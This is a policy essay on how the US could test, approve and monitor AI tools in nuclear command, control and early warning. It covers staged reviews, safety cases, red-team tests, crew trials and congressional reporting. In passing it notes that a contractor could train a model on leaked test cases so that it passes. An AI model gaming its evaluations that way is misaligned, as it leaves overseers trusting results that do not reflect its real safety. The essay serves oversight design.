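The Nuclear Weapons Council has directed the defence and energy departments' joint work on the stockpile since 1987, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Nuclear Weapons Council*. The council also had a duty to oversee NC3 until Congress removed that duty in December 2013, according to the amendment history in OpenJurist's *10 U.S.C. § 179*.

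The same act created a separate Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System. According to the U.S. Code's *Armed Forces Policy Council* pages, the council is responsible for NC3, including the system that assesses missile attacks. Its duties include overseeing performance assessments and identifying vulnerabilities, but the memo doesn't mention the council.

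Congress blurred the division in December 2025 by giving the Nuclear Weapons Council oversight of the Department of Defense's "nuclear deterrence activities", which could include NC3. The oversight council still seems the better place for the AI experts, because the Secretary of Defense can add other defence officials to the seven members named in law, none of whom is from the AI office or DARPA. The Nuclear Weapons Council's six seats are fixed by law, so only its subcommittees could take new members without an act of Congress.

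Whoever holds a seat also needs supporting staff. According to a Department of Defense handbook, the Nuclear Weapons Council's predecessor lost so much staff and stature that it could no longer analyse the costs of nuclear weapons effectively.

### Who could refuse a proposal

STRATCOM would help write the framework, apply it and then use the tools that passed. It also wants new technology. In 2024 its commander said it was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising NC3. But its crews would have to deal with the false alarms, and it knows better than any other body what an error could lead to. STRATCOM should therefore be able to reject a tool, but not to approve one alone.

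The AI office has a milder conflict of interest. It is responsible for testing AI, but Basumallik and colleagues report that Congress has also told it to create a task force on isolated environments for trying out AI, partly to speed up adoption. The memo doesn't require the independence from developers that nuclear surety reviewers must have.

It also gives nobody the power to refuse a proposal. The AI office would make sure that officials considering AI had completed and understood a risk assessment, but an official who understood that a tool was dangerous could still field it.

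The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests measuring how often a model invents facts, how far operators defer to it and how it behaves under attack. It doesn't set limits on how many invented facts, or how large a fall in operators' accuracy, would be acceptable. Its examples also suit generative models better than warning classifiers, whose false-alarm and missed-attack rates it leaves out. It doesn't call for a comparison with non-AI options either. A short memo can reasonably leave such details to the people who write the framework, but they would still have most of the work to do.

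### A sequence with stopping points

One workable arrangement would add an independent test team under the Pentagon's operational test office, staffed by testers from the Pentagon's AI office and nuclear specialists from the national laboratories. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could approve a high-risk tool only if both STRATCOM and the test team agreed. The Secretary could overrule an objection, but would have to give written reasons to the armed services committees.

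| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the need | Records of past alarms and exercises | STRATCOM and the oversight council | Nobody can show a shortfall, or the wording allows only AI |
| 2. Compare options | Performance, cost and risk of AI and non-AI options, with and without a change in launch policy | Oversight council; the President for launch policy | Another option does as well at lower risk |
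| 3. Sort by consequence | A map of who uses the output and what it can affect | Test team | An error could be catastrophic and nobody could catch it in time |
| 4. Test in the laboratory | Error rates on secret data, unfamiliar inputs, red-team attacks | Test team | The tool misses a limit set beforehand |
| 5. Try it with crews | Drills with planted errors and sudden loss of the tool | Test team | Crews reject fewer wrong outputs than they would without it |
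| 6. Run it in parallel | Live results that no decision-maker sees | Test team | It raises a false alarm that engineers can't explain |
| 7. Approve | A safety case and a written case against it | Deputy Secretary | STRATCOM or the test team objects |
| 8. Monitor | Logs and repeated drills | Warning centre's commander or test team | Errors pass the limit, or the inputs change |
| 9. Review updates | Comparison of the old and new versions | Test team | The earlier evidence no longer applies |

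The inexpensive steps come first, so a weak proposal can be rejected before anyone pays for trials. Reviewers should write down the stopping conditions before they see any results, or they will be tempted to relax a limit that a popular tool has just missed. A low-risk tool, such as a maintenance predictor that leaves inspections unchanged, could skip steps 5 and 6.

The test office would need more people for this after its recent cuts. It might get better facilities, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 asked for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

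#### Running a tool in parallel

In parallel operation, the tool receives live data but does not influence decisions. A one-way link carries the sensor readings to the tool, and a recorder stores the tool's output for analysts who are not on watch. The link has to be one-way to prevent a repeat of 1979, when test data reached the live warning system.

One year of parallel operation would provide only about a sixth of the quiet periods needed to show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, so the testers would also have to replay old recordings.

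Most of those periods are easy, so the testers should report the difficult ones separately. Even if a tool correctly judged all 78 possible threats that the warning centres discussed in 1979, that would show only that it probably errs in fewer than 4% of such cases.

Because of this separation, nobody would see the tool's warning in time if it detected a real attack that the crew had missed. The country would be no worse off than it is without the tool, but officials should accept this risk beforehand, because letting the crew check the output "just in case" would mean they were already using the tool.

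#### Reviewing an update

An unchanged error rate doesn't prove that an update is safe. Suppose the old and new versions each get 20 of 10,000 test cases wrong, but have only five of those errors in common. The crew may have learned when to distrust the old version, but the new one makes 15 errors they have never seen.

The amount of retesting could depend on the change:

- If an update only changes the software around the model and gives identical results on all the stored data, a check of the delivered files and the display may be enough.
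- If the developer retrains the model, the test team repeats the laboratory tests and replays, followed by a shorter period in parallel. It repeats the crew trials if the errors look different.
- If the tool gets a new task, new users or a new route to a decision, the review starts again from the statement of need.

A change in the sensors should also count as an update, even if the model's code stays the same. The new infrared warning satellites will produce data that a model trained on data from the old ones has never received.

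### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one claim and divides it into smaller ones that people can test. For a tool that merges sensor data, the main claim might be that version 1.0, displayed beside the separate sensor readings at one warning centre, makes the crew no more likely to accept a false alarm or dismiss a real attack. That would depend on at least four narrower claims:

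- The tool's error rates are within the agreed limits.
- A fault in the tool can't alter the separate infrared and radar displays.
- Crews reject its wrong outputs at least as often as crews without it.
- Crews can still do their work if it suddenly fails.

A reviewer who doubts one of these can find the test behind it and see what else depends on it. The format also allows different evidence for different tools, so a common framework wouldn't have to test a maintenance predictor the same way as a warning classifier.

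The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Step 7 therefore includes a written case against the tool, by people who gain nothing from its approval.

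A safety case can also make poor evidence look better than it is. The claim about missed attacks would rest largely on simulations, however well it fitted into the argument. Mathematical proof could strengthen some claims. According to an essay carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), it is becoming possible, for certain classes of problem, to prove that an AI system will never fail "under standard operating conditions". But a nuclear attack is far from standard conditions, so such a proof would still leave the most important claim open.

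A safety case, like a risk assessment, leaves out any cause of failure its writers didn't think of, and such omissions are harder to spot than weak claims.

### Taking sensor fusion through the steps

Suppose a contractor offers a machine-learning model that merges infrared and radar data for a warning crew. The figures here are invented.

**Need and options.** STRATCOM's records show that crews take five minutes to assess an alarm and spend two of them matching infrared tracks to radar tracks. This is a shortfall that software could reduce. If the crews had spent those two minutes waiting for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon, software could not have shortened the wait, and the review would end here.

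The model saves 100 seconds. A rule-based program that matches tracks by time and position saves 80, and engineers can read its rules. The extra 20 seconds and any errors the model avoids must therefore justify its extra risk. If the model makes as many errors as the rule-based program, the oversight council should reject it.

The contractor offers one display that replaces the separate readings with a merged picture and another that shows the merged picture beside them. The test team rejects the first because a single fault could make two sensors appear to agree. It lets the second continue only if each sensor must still report an attack separately before the centre raises an alarm.

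**Laboratory tests.** The test team compares the model with the present system and the rule-based program at the same delay after launch. Any of these results would lead to rejection:

- The model raises more false alarms than either alternative at the same missed-attack rate.
- It still reports strong agreement between the sensors when the radar channel is empty.
- It misses many more missiles of a type left out of its training data, or many more attacks from another team's simulator.
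- A red team finds one deceptive signal that fools the model and also gets past the separate displays.
- The contractor can't say where the training data came from. Speakers at a symposium described by IGCC, a University of California research institute, worried that data of questionable quality could lead to escalatory decisions.

The team plants 300 wrong outputs in drills for crews with the tool, and gives the same cases to similar crews without it. The crews without the tool reject the false picture in 240 cases (80%), and those with it do so in 225 (75%). With samples this size, the tool's true effect on the rejection rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about two.

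Whether the tool passes depends on who has the burden of proof. It passes if the testers must prove that it does harm, but fails if the contractor must show that any fall is smaller than, say, three points. The contractor should carry the burden for a tool whose errors could reach the President, and that has to be written into the rule before the drill. In this case, the team sends the display back for redesign, and the tool passes a larger trial the following year.

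**Parallel operation and approval.** The tool has raised one false alarm across a year of parallel operation and a replay of old recordings. Engineers trace it to a satellite falling out of orbit, and the contractor retrains the model on similar cases. Retraining creates a new version, so the laboratory tests start again. The team would have rejected the tool if the engineers had not found the cause.

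The Deputy Secretary then approves one version for use at one centre for two years, only as extra information. The U.S. Code could delay its use, because the department can't spend money on a change to NC3 that reduces the warning time leaders get of a strategic missile attack until it has notified Congress and waited a year. This would apply if the centre began holding back warnings until the merged picture was ready. A change that made warnings faster but less reliable would not require this notice.

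The centre's commander can switch off the merged picture at any time. The test team suspends approval if the tool exceeds its false-alarm limit, if crews do worse in later drills, or if a new satellite starts to feed it data.

### Four objections

#### Delay

Basumallik and colleagues report that Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote "speed wins" in a January 2026 memo. A slow review does delay the benefits of a good tool. If the present system produces one serious false alarm every ten years and the tool would halve that rate, a three-year review would mean roughly a one in seven chance of a false alarm that the tool would have prevented. But the tool might also make crews worse at rejecting the false alarms that remain, and only the trials can show whether it does.

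The team could save time by replaying recordings during the crew trials. An emergency waiver might also be reasonable if it had an end date. Basumallik and colleagues warn that waivers of the department's rules on autonomous weapons might otherwise last for years without attention from Congress.

#### Leaks

A thorough safety case lists a tool's weaknesses, so it would be valuable to an adversary. A contractor could also use leaked test cases to train a model to pass. The June 2026 memorandum calls for shared exchanges of AI data and models across several secure networks, which could make testing easier but a leak more damaging. The test team could limit the harm by storing the test data, the red team's results and the sensor details separately, and letting few people see all three. Skipping the review would leave the weaknesses in place, and an adversary might find them first.

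#### Box-ticking

Basumallik and colleagues fear that the senior officials on the Pentagon's new AI committee will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the harder disagreements. An NC3 review could go the same way. One way to check the reviewers would be to give them five tools in which another team had planted faults. If they approved two of the five, their other approvals would deserve little trust.

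#### Vendors

The United States can't replicate the commercial AI it depends on or easily stop using it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company could change a model after approval or stop supplying it.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement would let the test team examine an update before it takes effect. The memorandum doesn't give the team the right to inspect the training data, so a contract would have to grant it.

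An NC3 tool could also lose its supplier for reasons unrelated to its performance, such as a dispute over permitted uses. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Under the memorandum, agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

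For a high-risk use, the government should be able to run the approved version on its own computers. This is realistic for a small fusion model built for the purpose, but would be harder for a large language model that a company runs for many customers.

### What the public and Congress could see

The department could publish the steps of the review, the kinds of test, the office responsible for each decision, and the number of proposals it had approved and rejected. It could also publish limits that compare a tool with the present system, such as "no more missed attacks than now", because these would not reveal how well the present system performs. It would have to keep actual error rates, sensor details and successful deceptions secret.

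Cleared members of Congress and their staff could read the full safety case, the case against it and any decision to overrule the testers. Some channels for this already exist. Under *10 U.S.C. § 492b*, as it stood in late 2024, defence and energy officials must brief the armed services committees every May and November on nuclear policy, operations and technology, and on similar topics the committees request, which could include AI. The requirement expires on 1 January 2028, so unless Congress extends it, only two briefings remain after 2026.

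The Nuclear Weapons Council must report to Congress twice a year on its decisions, the reasons for them and the options it considered, according to OpenJurist. The oversight council, by contrast, has had no duty to submit a general annual report since January 2021. It must still decide each year whether the attack-warning system meets requirements for availability, survivability and endurance, and the department must explain to Congress any failure to meet them. Congress could add accuracy to those requirements, and could require the oversight council to report its AI decisions as fully as the Nuclear Weapons Council reports its own.

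The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft defence act would cover system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful records, because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose a fusion tool gives 40 wrong outputs in a year and crews catch 38. The two they miss would reveal a problem with the crews' checks as well as the tool, and the rate at which crews miss errors, 5%, could replace a guess in an estimate of the risk of accidental launch.

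The repository would have to record how often crews used the tool, because 40 errors in 400 assessments is a much higher error rate than 40 in 400,000. Crews also have to be able to report their own mistakes without punishment. Reports may then rise because people have become more honest, so officials shouldn't assume that the tool has become worse.

Congress used to receive some of this information directly. Until December 2022, the Secretary of Defense had to notify the defence committees within 14 days of learning of any "unplanned, irregular, or abnormal event" in NC3, whatever its cause. Congress then repealed that provision, though it may have put a similar duty elsewhere in the law. The old definition would suit a repository well because it would cover an AI tool's strange output even before anyone knew whether the model, the data or the crew had caused it.
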